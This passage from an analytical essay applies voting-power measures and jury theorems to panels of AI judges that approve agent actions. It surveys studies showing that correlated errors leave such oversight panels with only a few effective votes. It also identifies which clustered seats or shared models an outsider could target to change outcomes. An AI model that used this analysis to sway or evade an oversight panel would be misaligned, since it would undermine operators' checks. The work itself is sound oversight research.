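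Two measures that use only the voting record can't detect this difference:

| Measure | Scalia | Thomas | Ginsburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being decisive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Passage rate when the judge votes yes, minus the rate when the judge votes no | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Causal measure, Thomas follows Scalia | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Causal measure, shared political views | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

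*On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) calls the first of these absolute influence and the second conditional influence. The two are equal when votes are independent but generally differ otherwise. The 2008 draft by Bovens and Beisbart mistakenly states that the causal measure equals conditional influence whenever no vote has a causal effect on another. But in their own example of a court with shared views, the causal measure is 0.5 for Scalia and conditional influence is 0.9. In an earlier draft, Bovens and Beisbart (2007) derive the equality only for independent votes, where it holds.

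The court figures are the same in both drafts. The published version, *Measuring voting power for dependent voters through causal models* (Bovens and Beisbart, 2011), again presents the measure as an average treatment effect and proves that it equals the Banzhaf measure when votes are independent coin flips.

The causal measure also avoids crediting a powerless voter with influence for agreeing with a dictator. If Scalia has three of the five votes on the court, Scalia's influence is 1 and the other two judges have none, however often they agree with Scalia. Thomas would have as much influence as Scalia only if Thomas's vote fully determined Scalia's.

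Influence can be negative under this measure. If Thomas and Ginsburg dislike Scalia so much that they always vote the other way, changing Scalia's vote from no to yes makes a proposal fail, so his influence is −1. A critic on an AI panel might have negative influence if the other members had instructions to argue against it.

### Correlation with and without copying

Different kinds of influence can produce the same correlation between votes. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, considers voters who each follow an outside opinion leader with probability π and otherwise use their own judgment. If the leader and all the voters are equally likely to be right, any two votes have a correlation of π². If one voter instead copies another with probability π, the correlation is π. A correlation of 0.64 could therefore mean that two members each follow an outside source 80% of the time, or that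 one of them copies the other 64% of the time.

Bovens and Beisbart return to Machover's five voters and suppose that they vote in sequence, each influenced by everyone who voted earlier. In voting order, their influences are then 2/3, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 0. The fourth figure could be anything from 0 to 1/3, because it depends on how later voters would respond to combinations of votes that never occur. The figures also depend on the assumed order. If the last voter had voted first, that voter would have the most influence, but the voting record would be the same.

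If the five vote in secret and respond to the same features of each proposal, nobody's vote affects anybody else's. The causal measure then equals each voter's chance of being decisive, which is zero, the result Machover found absurd. The measure avoids this result only when some voters sway others, so it assigns no power to any member of a panel of perfect copies that vote separately.

Bovens and Beisbart acknowledge that one could reasonably think Scalia has more influence when Thomas tends to agree with him. They suggest capturing this by rescaling the three judges' influence values to sum to one. Scalia's share then rises from 1/3 when votes are independent to 1/2 when he and Thomas always agree. But it rises only because Ginsburg loses influence, while Scalia's value before rescaling stays at 0.5. On a panel of perfect copies, all the values are zero, so they can't be rescaled to sum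 to one.

### Whether numbers give an individual power

Some philosophers think each member of a like-minded majority does have extra power. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* (2021), the political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that standard views of power leave out the "power of numbers" and so can't explain the inequality that members of a persistent minority face. Members of the majority can count on others to vote as they do, even without having power over them. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) formally sets out Abizadeh's measure, which gives partial credit to everyone on the winning side. With five equal voters, each winner scores 1 in a 3–2 vote, 3/4 in a 4–1 vote and 3/5 in a unanimous one. Machover's voters average 0.6 each, so they are no longer powerless. But the winners' scores always add up to three, so any five interchangeable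 voters average 0.6, whether they are perfect copies or toss coins independently.

Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, reply with a case in which 2,000,001 white voters always outvote 1,000,000 black voters. If one white voter had voted the other way, the other 2,000,000 would still have voted as they did, and the dissenter would have lost. A white voter looks more powerful than a black voter only if we assume that whatever changed this one vote would have changed the others too. Ingham and Kolodny compare this to Jones, who prays for rain on exactly the mornings when rain is forecast. If Jones had not prayed, the forecast would presumably have been dry, but that doesn't give Jones power over the weather. They also give a five-voter example in which one voter usually loses but is sometimes decisive, while another usually wins but is never decisive.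 But they accept that the white majority has more power as a group than the black minority.

Abizadeh (2025) argues in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* that people can have power over outcomes they do nothing to cause. One example is a small business owner whose family ties prevent them from moving away. The government keeps taxes low because other owners would leave if it raised them. If owners came to prefer higher taxes that paid for a skilled workforce, the government would raise taxes, and the immobile owner would again get what they wanted. Abizadeh counts this as power rather than luck because the outcome varies systematically with the owner's preferences. By this standard, Machover's powerless voter would also have power if a shared social position explained why the voter and the dictator always agreed.

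This may be a reasonable way to think about political equality, where it matters whether people get what they want. But the operator of an AI panel wants to know what would change the panel's decisions. For that purpose Ingham and Kolodny have the better argument, because changing one copy's vote doesn't change the others, while changing the model behind them could change them all.

### The influence of a shared model

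Bovens and Beisbart apply their measure only to voters, but the same calculation works for a cause that several voters share. Suppose each of the three copies on the seven-seat panel independently departs from the model's usual verdict 11% of the time, so that their votes have a correlation of 0.6, and the four outsiders vote by coin toss. A proposal then passes about 85% of the time if the model's verdict is yes and about 15% of the time if it is no. The verdict therefore has an influence of 0.70, compared with 0.275 for any one copy's vote.

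The verdict's influence is zero if the copies ignore it. If they always follow it, its influence is 7/8, the same as the power of the three copies as a group. For a partly correlated cluster, the verdict's influence is more informative than the group's power because it depends on how reliably the copies act together. But to use this measure, an operator has to know that a shared verdict causes the correlation between their votes.

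This influence belongs to whoever can change the verdict, such as the model's developer or whoever wrote a shared prompt, even if they have no seat on the panel. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives a similar example of an observer who has no vote on a committee but is likely to convince its members.

### Testing influence by changing votes

An obvious objection to the causal measure is that causes are hard to discover. Beisbart thinks the group measures have an advantage because they don't need causal information. Bovens and Beisbart replied in 2007 that nobody can measure a voter's influence through other voters without causal information, and that any uncertainty about the causes should carry over into the measure. The order of voting can help identify causes, since Scalia can't be copying a vote that Thomas hasn't yet cast. They also suggest an experiment to "toggle" Scalia's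 vote and see whether Thomas follows.

An operator can do this properly with AI systems, but nobody can with a real court, because the judges would remember the first hearing. The operator can save everything each panel member reads, replace one critic's vote with its opposite, and rerun the other critics from the point at which they see that vote. Since the critics may answer differently each time, the operator should run both the original and the changed version many times and compare how often the action passes. The causal measure is the difference between these two rates, averaged over a representative set of cases.

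Critics usually explain their votes, so if the operator changes a vote from reject to approve but leaves the critic's list of faults in place, the other members will see a contradictory message. The operator can remove the explanation to test the influence of the vote alone. To test the vote and the argument together, the operator needs a plausible explanation for the opposite verdict, which the same critic could perhaps write. The two tests could give very different results if the other members respond mainly to reasons.

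A judge's influence may also depend on the type of case. Bovens and Beisbart imagine that Scalia leads the other judges on economic issues but repels them on social morality, and they recommend a separate calculation for each. A single average could hide this difference, because positive and negative influence would partly cancel out. Similarly, a critic might sway the rest of a panel on security flaws but not on efficiency.

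A more theoretical objection is that the causal measure mixes a voter's power under the rule with their ability to persuade others. Someone interested only in the rule could say that Machover's five voters have no power through their votes, and that our intuition that they have power is about something else. Bovens and Beisbart answer that casting a vote can itself affect how others vote. They also think that the two kinds of influence are too entangled in real life to separate.

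On an AI panel, an operator can separate a vote's direct influence from its influence through other votes by changing it at two different points. If the judges in the first version of the court were AI systems, changing Scalia's vote before Thomas saw it would show an influence of 0.9. Changing it only in the final count, after Thomas had voted, would show an influence of 0.5. The remaining 0.4 comes from Scalia's effect on Thomas.

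The results also suggest that the remedy for a cluster depends on why its members vote alike. If they copy each other, hiding their votes until everyone has voted should make them more independent. If the cause is a shared model or prompt, hiding the votes will make no difference, and the operator would have to change what the members share.

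## The view that shared errors matter more than power

Many people who build AI panels add judges so that the panel will approve sound actions and stop bad ones more reliably than a single model would. They care more about how many independent opinions the panel contains than about which member has the most influence.

On this view, all that matters is how often the panel's decisions are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls this perspective epistemic, as opposed to a procedural one, which focuses on participation and legitimacy.

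### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem behind GenLayer's design dates from 1785. The Marquis de Condorcet considered a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of n voters is right with the same probability a, which is above one half, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. If n is odd, the majority is right with probability

sum of C(n, k) aᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over all k greater than n/2.

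This probability rises toward 1 as n grows. When each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three judges and 98.0% with nine.

Secret voting doesn't guarantee the independence the theorem requires, since two jurors who hear the same lying witness will tend to be wrong together.

### The effective number of votes

To measure the damage, give each judge a score of 1 for every case it gets wrong and 0 for every case it gets right. Let φ be the average correlation between two judges' scores. If k judges each have error rate e, the share of the panel that is wrong varies from case to case with variance

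[e(1 − e)/k] × [1 + (k − 1)φ].

For n independent judges, the variance would be e(1 − e)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ].

A panel of k judges whose errors have correlation φ is equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. This number is k when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. As the panel grows, it approaches 1/φ, so with an error correlation of 0.1, even a thousand judges are equivalent to only about ten independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the factor 1 + (k − 1)φ to work on jury theorems by Boland in 1989 and Ladha in 1992. Survey statisticians use the same formula because people from one neighborhood tend to give similar answers.

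*Odds Law* (2026) points out that the formula matches the variance of the vote share, not the panel's accuracy. Suppose two panels have judges who are all right 80% of the time on average. On the first panel, each judge has a 95% chance of being right on half the cases and a 65% chance on the other half. On the second, the chance is 85% on nine cases in ten and 35% on the tenth. Within each type of case, the judges err independently. Both panels have an error correlation of 0.14. With nine judges, both have 4.2 effective votes and are right about 91% of the time. But if the operator keeps adding judges, the first panel's accuracy approaches 100% while the second's stays near 90%, because on one case in ten most of its judges share a misconception that adding more judges does not correct.

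### Kohli's nine judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured error correlation on a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three collections, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, in which 100 people had labeled every item, and treated the most common human label as correct. For MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. For AlphaNLI, they picked the more plausible of two hypotheses. Another 1,000 items came from RewardBench, where the models chose the better of two responses to a prompt and the right choice was fixed in advance.

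| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy if judges were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel got two more items right than its best member, Qwen3-32B, but Kohli had to break eleven ties arbitrarily. On the other three datasets, the best member beat the panel.

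All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. They gave a unanimous answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. An operator who skips human review whenever a panel is unanimous would therefore be taking a much bigger risk than if the judges' errors were independent.

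The 94% prediction does not apply directly to a panel that approves or rejects. Kohli simulated judges that voted independently but kept their individual error rates and tendencies to confuse particular labels. With three labels, independent judges' wrong votes often split between two answers, so the right answer can win with four of nine votes instead of the five it would need on a yes-or-no question. On a yes-or-no question, nine independent judges with the same average accuracy, 67.5%, would be right about 87% of the time. The real panel would still fall well short of this, but by less than the 22 points Kohli reports.

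Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the sampling temperature all left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Using models from different companies didn't help much. Error correlations were about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same company and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Panels of five drawn from the nine judges had 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four judges added only 0.22. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the MNLI panel slightly more accurate.

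Karge's model of a hidden opinion leader helps explain how a correlation of this size could cancel most of the benefit of voting. If the leader is as accurate as the judges, an error correlation of 0.391 means that each judge follows the leader about 63% of the time. Suppose everyone is 90% accurate. When the leader is right, the panel almost always is too. When the leader is wrong, each judge has only a 34% chance of being right, so the majority is usually wrong. Nine such judges would be right 91.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for nine independent ones, and adding more judges would lower this towards 90%. A large panel can reliably correct the leader's mistakes only if each judge is still more likely to be right than wrong when the leader is wrong, which here requires an error correlation below about 0.20.

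### Doubts about the answer key

Some of what Kohli counts as shared error may be disagreement about language. Fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the "correct" label on 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, and 36 of the 51 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. The RewardBench results partly address this worry, because the benchmark's correct answers don't depend on a vote of annotators and its error correlation was still the highest of the four.

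Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three human-labeled sets, and suggests that the lack of independence is specific to AI judges. This comparison favors people because the answer key is the majority opinion of the same annotators. Any mistake that most of them shared counts as the right answer, and the AI judges that avoided it count as wrong. A fair comparison would need questions whose answers were settled without relying on those annotators.

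### Weighted votes and other remedies

If the judges differ in accuracy, counting their votes equally wastes information. Kohli tried three other ways of combining the votes, which might recover some of the loss. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without knowing the correct answers. It lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy gave 72.2% on MNLI and made no difference on the other sets. Giving less weight to judges with correlated errors worked best on RewardBench, where it closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction, but it made AlphaNLI worse. The best single judge beat all three methods on every set except MNLI.

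These methods used only the judges' votes, but AI judges can also write out their reasons. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the steps where several agents' arguments diverge and has another model compare the evidence for each branch. Across four ways of organizing the agents, the system was about three percentage points more accurate than majority voting. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but some agent had the right answer, it chose the right answer 65% of the time. So Kohli's results are strong evidence that reweighting votes does little, but they don't rule out gains from reading the arguments. Even this method has no right answer to choose in cases like Kohli's 51, where every judge was wrong.

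### When a panel beats its best member

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested juries of small models with at most 14 billion parameters. The judges saw a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible juries of three from the five most accurate of their 16 judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, the worst 88.82%, and the best single judge, Phi-4, 89.55%. The best jury's lead of 0.06 points over Phi-4 is half the standard error of about 0.12, and it probably overstates the benefit of using a jury because that jury was the best of ten. If the members of the best jury had made independent errors, the jury would have been right about 97% of the time.

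Larger panels can do worse than their best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on legal questions, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the right answer often lost the vote even when some models had chosen it.

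But voting can still help when the effective number of votes is low. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) gave seven models three different prompts each, making 21 judges, and asked them whether product descriptions supported claims such as a laptop stand being silver. The average error correlation was 0.36, which makes the 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their majority vote was still more accurate than any single judge. Some of that advantage comes from the scoring, because a human expert checked every item on which the majority disagreed with the original label, but only a sample of those on which it agreed. A judge that correctly disagreed with the majority on an unchecked item would usually have counted as wrong.

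*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports that a majority vote among three classifiers was more accurate than any one of them, even though all three used the same model. The classifiers categorized speakers at city council meetings, and each received different inputs. Individually they were 84.7 to 86.7% accurate, and their majority vote was 87.7% accurate. Between 24 and 30% of each classifier's errors were ones that neither of the others made, so the majority could correct them.

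Whether a panel beats its best member depends on how far ahead that member is and how much the judges' errors overlap. A majority vote lets weak judges outvote a strong one. If the judges are about equally good, the panel can gain slightly even when only a few of their mistakes are separate. To rely on the best member instead, the operator has to know which one it is, and finding out requires cases with known answers. A judge picked at random from Kohli's nine would have had an expected accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI, 4.5 points below the panel. That is a reasonable argument for a panel when nobody has tested the judges on the task, though a more modest one than Condorcet's theorem seems to offer.

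### Vote correlation and error correlation

Most of the earlier calculations used the correlation between votes, which can be high simply because the judges are good.

Suppose the right answer is yes half the time, and two judges are each right with probability a, whichever answer is correct. Their errors are independent. They cast the same vote when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability a² + (1 − a)². Since each votes yes half the time, the correlation between their votes is twice this probability minus one, or

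(2a − 1)².

At 90% accuracy the judges agree on 82% of cases and their votes have a correlation of 0.64, even though their errors are independent. Zwillinger's model gives the same correlation for a team with a cohesion of 0.9, because the mathematics is the same with the correct answer in place of the leader's vote. An operator who fitted the model to the votes of two accurate, unrelated judges would therefore mistake them for a highly cohesive team.

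If the errors have correlation φ, the probability of agreement rises by 2φa(1 − a). *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) derives the same relationship for vision models, to show that raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy. The correlation between votes becomes 1 − 4a(1 − a)(1 − φ). The following table compares independent errors with the error correlation Kohli found on MNLI:

| Accuracy of each judge | Agreement, φ = 0 | Vote correlation, φ = 0 | Agreement, φ = 0.391 | Vote correlation, φ = 0.391 |
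|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52.0% | 0.04 | 70.8% | 0.42 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 77.2% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 82.0% | 0.64 | 89.0% | 0.78 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 0.96 | 98.8% | 0.98 |

When judges are 99% accurate, the agreement rates of a panel worth nine independent votes and a panel worth two differ by less than one percentage point. High agreement among competent judges is therefore not evidence for or against a cluster, and the voting record alone can't show whether one exists. The operator needs enough cases with known answers for the judges to make a fair number of mistakes.

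In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) base their measure of model similarity on the same correction for accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, they also count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, since models that make different errors are less alike than models that choose the same wrong answer. An approve-or-reject vote has only one wrong answer, so it can't show this difference.

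The link between accuracy and agreement is also a problem for the Banzhaf measure. On an ideal nine-seat panel whose members are 90% accurate and share mistakes only by chance, a member is decisive far less often than the measure implies, as on the earlier panel whose members each approved 90% of proposals. Felsenthal and Machover's argument from ignorance doesn't help here, because anyone who sets up a panel to find the right answer expects its members to be right more often than not, and that implies correlated votes. The coin-flip assumption therefore fails even on a panel without a cluster. It would hold if the members were no better than chance and erred independently.

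### What the effective number leaves out

Power theorists can reply that the effective number of votes describes the panel as a whole and doesn't identify who could tip a decision. If three of seven judges have an error correlation of 0.6 with one another and the other four err independently, the average over all 21 pairs is 0.086 and the panel has 4.6 effective votes. A panel in which every pair has a correlation of 0.086 also has 4.6 effective votes, but it has no distinct group of correlated judges. In the first panel, one faulty update to whatever the three judges share could mislead nearly half the panel, and the operator knows which seats to change.

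Weights don't enter the formula either. Suppose an operator gave one of Kohli's nine judges nine votes and left the others with one each. That judge would decide every case alone, but the nine judges' errors would be as correlated as before, and the effective number would still be 2.18.

This view also leaves out the quota, which can matter more than the correlation. Li and Hai had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They then formed committees from these models and set penalties for wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Under simple majority, the average loss was 60.3 on their scale. Choosing the quota to suit the penalties, while treating errors as independent, reduced the loss to 52.5. Taking the measured correlations into account reduced it further to 50.8. About four fifths of the improvement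 therefore came from matching the quota to the penalties, though the correlations changed which quota was best in 41% of cases.

A more basic problem is that independence doesn't help without accuracy. Nine judges who toss coins have uncorrelated errors and nine effective votes, but they are right only half the time. In Kohli's results, the panel had the fewest effective votes on RewardBench, which was also the set where it was most accurate. Choosing judges only to raise the number of effective votes could make a panel worse, so any diversity requirement also needs a minimum standard of accuracy.

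Those who worry about shared errors can reply equally well that Kohli's judges had one vote each, so the Banzhaf measure rates them as equals and would not have revealed the problem with the 51 items. No judge could have corrected the result on those items by changing its own vote.

One result connects the two concerns. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* considers members who are each right with probability a, above one half, and whose votes may depend on each other in any way. For each member, compare how often the panel is right when that member is right with how often the panel is right when that member is wrong. This is the conditional influence described earlier, applied to correct answers instead of yes votes. If the difference is at most δ for every member, a weighted majority is wrong with probability at most

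δa(1 − a) / (a − 1/2).

With 90% accurate members and δ = 0.1, the panel is right at least 97.7% of the time, no matter how the members' errors are related. Perfect copies have δ = 1, which lowers the guarantee to 77.5%. So accurate members can't form an unreliable majority unless the panel's success is closely tied to the success of at least some of them. The theorem fails if δ is replaced by a member's chance of being decisive, because that chance is zero for three or more perfect copies under simple majority. The theorem also does not extend to rules other than weighted majorities.

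All of these calculations require a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Whether a program passes its tests has such an answer, but the right decision about an agent's action may depend on how much risk is acceptable or whose interests come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in politics the question is often ambiguous. Voters in a presidential election may be choosing whoever would best promote the public good or whoever would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and a vote that is correct by one standard can be wrong by the other. When an AI panel faces a question like this and nobody has fixed the standard, its members' errors are undefined and can't be correlated, but the operator can still ask which members could change the result.

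## Does a predictable cluster hold power? One panel under every measure

Suppose a panel has nine equal seats and needs five yes votes. Four similar AI systems form a cluster, and five unrelated systems hold the other seats. The cluster follows Zwillinger's team model, with the shared model's usual verdict in the role of the leader. That verdict is yes with probability L, and each member follows it with probability p, the cohesion. The five outsiders vote by independent fair coin flips. The measures give widely different results for this panel, and they differ most when everyone knows in advance how the cluster will vote.

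### The calculations

Under the voting rule alone, a member is decisive when exactly four of the other eight vote yes. This has probability C(8,4)/2⁸ = 70/256, or 0.273, for every seat. The cluster's four seats together have 4/9 of the Banzhaf index, or 44%.

Fusing the cluster gives the game [5; 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The bloc decides the outcome unless the outsiders are unanimous, so its measure is 1 − 2/32 = 0.9375. An outsider is decisive only when the other four outsiders all vote against the bloc, which has probability 1/16, or 0.0625. The bloc's index is therefore

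0.9375 / (0.9375 + 5 × 0.0625) = 0.75.

The bloc has 44% of the seats but 75% of the Banzhaf index. Its Shapley–Shubik index is lower, at 67%. That index considers every order in which the six players could vote, and the bloc brings the total to five votes unless it comes first or last, so it is decisive in four of its six possible positions.

The four members' separate measures add up to 1.094, which is too large to be a probability. Marichal and Mathonet (2012) give a formula that corrects the sum exactly in *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions*. It adds an interaction term for every larger subset with an odd number of members, which here means the four subsets of three. Each term is −0.039, and 1.094 − 4 × 0.039 gives 0.9375 again.

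For a cluster that is only partly cohesive, let v be the probability that it supplies the votes a proposal still needs:

| Outsiders voting yes | Probability | Votes the cluster must add | v at p = 0.5 | v at p = 0.9, L = 1/2 | v at p = 1, L = 1/2 | v at p = 0.9, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/32 | 4 | 0.063 | 0.328 | 0.5 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 10/32 | 3 | 0.313 | 0.476 | 0.5 | 0.948 |
| 3 | 10/32 | 2 | 0.688 | 0.524 | 0.5 | 0.996 |
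| 4 | 5/32 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.672 | 0.5 | 1.000 |

Zwillinger takes the smaller of v and 1 − v in each row and averages over the rows. At p = 0.9 and L = 1/2 this gives

2 × (5/32 × 0.328 + 10/32 × 0.476) = 0.400.

The same cluster casts 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0 yes votes with probabilities 0.328, 0.148, 0.049, 0.148 and 0.328. An outsider is decisive when the other four outsiders bring the total to exactly four yes votes, which they do in 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 of their 16 combinations, respectively. Weighting these counts by the cluster's probabilities gives the outsider a 0.133 chance of being decisive. A similar sum over the other three members and the five outsiders gives 0.198 for a member of the cluster.

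The causal measure of Bovens and Beisbart depends on why the members agree. If the four members always agree because they share their training, changing one vote from yes to no leaves the other three at yes, and the proposal needs yes votes from two outsiders instead of one. Its chance of passing falls from 31/32 to 26/32, so the member's influence is 5/32, or 0.156. If the other three instead copy that member, changing its vote changes all four. The chance of passing then falls from 31/32 to 1/32, so the member's influence is 30/32, or 0.9375.

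The table collects the results, with Zwillinger's figures before rescaling. (They are on half the scale of the others, so 0.469 corresponds to 0.9375.)

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9, L = 1/2 | p = 1, L = 1/2 | p = 0.9, L = 1 | p = 1, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any seat, from the rule alone | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| Cluster's influence, Zwillinger | 0.215 | 0.400 | 0.469 | 0.071 | 0 |
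| Outsider's chance of being decisive | 0.273 | 0.133 | 0.0625 | 0.133 | 0.0625 |
| Cluster member's chance of being decisive | 0.273 | 0.198 | 0.156 | 0.198 | 0.156 |
| Power of the cluster as a group | 0.9375 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
| Causal influence of the shared verdict | 0 | 0.795 | 0.9375 | 0.795 | 0.9375 |
| Effective number of votes | 9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 9 | – |

The effective number in the last row is calculated from vote correlations, since this panel has no answer key. At p = 0.9 and L = 1, the effective number is still nine because the members' votes are uncorrelated. When all four always vote yes, the correlation between their votes is undefined.

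In the last two columns the cluster's verdict is always yes. Only Zwillinger's figure and the effective number differ from those in the matching columns with L = 1/2. The other rows stay the same because the outsiders are as likely to leave a proposal a given number of votes short as to give it that many to spare. A cluster certain to vote yes therefore has a power of 0 by one measure and 0.94 by another. Both figures are calculated correctly, but they measure different things.

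### Whom it is worth persuading

One reason to measure power is to find the best voter to persuade or bribe. In *Circumstantial Power*, Freixas and Pons take the position of an outside observer with this aim and ask how much a change in a voter's view of a proposal would alter its chance of passing. Machover's discussion note showed that, for an independent voter, this effect is proportional to the voter's chance of being decisive.

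A perfectly cohesive cluster can be treated as one such voter. A lobbyist who secures all four yes votes raises the chance of passing by 0.9375 × (1 − L), and an opponent who secures four no votes lowers it by 0.9375 × L. Zwillinger's measure is the smaller of these two changes. If the cluster already votes yes every time (L = 1), the lobbyist gains nothing and the measure is zero, but the opponent could still lower the chance of passing by 0.9375.

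At p = 0.9 and L = 1, securing the cluster's yes votes would raise the chance of passing by 0.071, again equal to Zwillinger's figure, while securing its no votes would lower it by 0.866. The sizes of these two changes always add up to the group's power. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) similarly defines a separate influence towards each outcome, because a voter may have a lot of influence towards one and very little towards the other.

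So a score of zero misleads anyone who wants to defeat a proposal that the cluster supports. Changing one outsider's vote from a coin flip to a certain no would lower the chance of passing by only 0.031. Changing the vote of one of the four copies from yes to no would lower it by 0.156, and changing all four would lower it by 0.9375.

Zwillinger could reply that a voter who always says yes is also the one whose vote is hardest to change. That is plausible for a senator with a long record and a party to answer to, but much less safe to assume of an AI critic, whose steady record may only mean that nobody has yet shown it an input that would change its vote. Four copies may also all respond to the same input, so an input that changes one copy's vote would change the others' too.

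### Who could change the result

The group's power is the probability that the outsiders' votes alone don't decide the outcome. In computer science, this idea goes back to Ben-Or and Linial, who studied how participants can agree on a random bit when some of them cheat. Marichal and Mathonet show that this probability doesn't depend on how often the group's own members vote yes, even when the outsiders' approval rates differ from one half.

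On Beisbart's view, a cluster that always votes yes therefore keeps its power, because it still has the opportunity to vote no. Denying this would be the exercise fallacy described earlier.

The political theorist Keith Dowding reaches a similar view by separating power from luck. *Power and Luck* (2012) quotes the definition of an actor's power as the probability of getting what they want if they act, across all worlds that differ from ours only in what other people prefer. On the nine-seat panel, a copy that always votes yes gets its way 96.9% of the time. If the other eight members, including its fellow copies, all voted by coin flip, this would fall to 63.7%. Dowding would presumably attribute the 33-point difference to luck. But if the cluster is treated as a single actor, it gets its way 96.9% of the time because of its own four votes, and little of its success is luck.

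The dispute over preferences predates the one over AI panels. Braham and Holler (2005) argue in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* that measures of power should ignore what the players want. They regard power as a disposition, which something has whether or not it ever shows. Sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet, and on this view a cluster that never votes no can still have the power to defeat a proposal.

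Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that dispositions come in degrees. For example, plutonium and the xenon isotope used in lung scans are both carcinogenic, but not to the same extent. To measure a player's power, they would weight each situation by how likely it is to arise when everyone acts on their preferences and anticipates the others' actions. A situation that could never arise would get no weight.

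This is a good argument for letting other members' behavior affect a player's power, but it gives little support for scoring the predictable cluster at zero. The situations to weight are the outsiders' 32 equally likely combinations of votes, and the cluster decides the outcome in 30 of them. The outsiders in this example don't react to the cluster. If they did, the calculation would change, because a critic that knew four approvals were certain might examine each script more carefully, or might stop making the effort.

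Napel and Widgrén also question the line between what a player can't do and what it won't do. Braham and Holler would delete an option that a phobia rules out but keep one that the player merely dislikes. Napel and Widgrén answer that a strong aversion shades into a phobia. They quote David Hume, who felt as safe from an armed enemy restrained by fear of the magistrate as from one in chains. The same difficulty arises with AI critics on a panel. Four copies might approve everything because a software fault discards their rejections, or because training made them lenient. The fault seems to remove an option, while the training seems to create a preference, but both have the same effect on the panel and an operator could correct either.

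Another of their objections favors the Banzhaf measure here. They find it surprising that a measure of political power coincides with the Birnbaum index, which engineers use to rate how much a system's reliability depends on one component. Human voters, unlike electrical parts, think about what the others will do. But an operator who installs critics to vote separately on simulation scripts is in much the same position as the engineer, and a whole system can depend on a component that has never failed.

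Beisbart therefore has the better case on the question of who *could* change the result, and the cluster scores 0.9375 on that question no matter how often it has voted the same way.

Changing the voting rule offers only limited protection, at least on large panels. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani consider a body of n members who each send a message of any length, and any rule that turns these messages into one of two outcomes. They prove that some coalition of at most about n/√(log n) members can force one of the outcomes with probability close to 1 if the other members send independent, uniformly random messages. The coalition may choose its messages after seeing everyone else's. This settled a conjecture Ehud Friedgut published in 2004.

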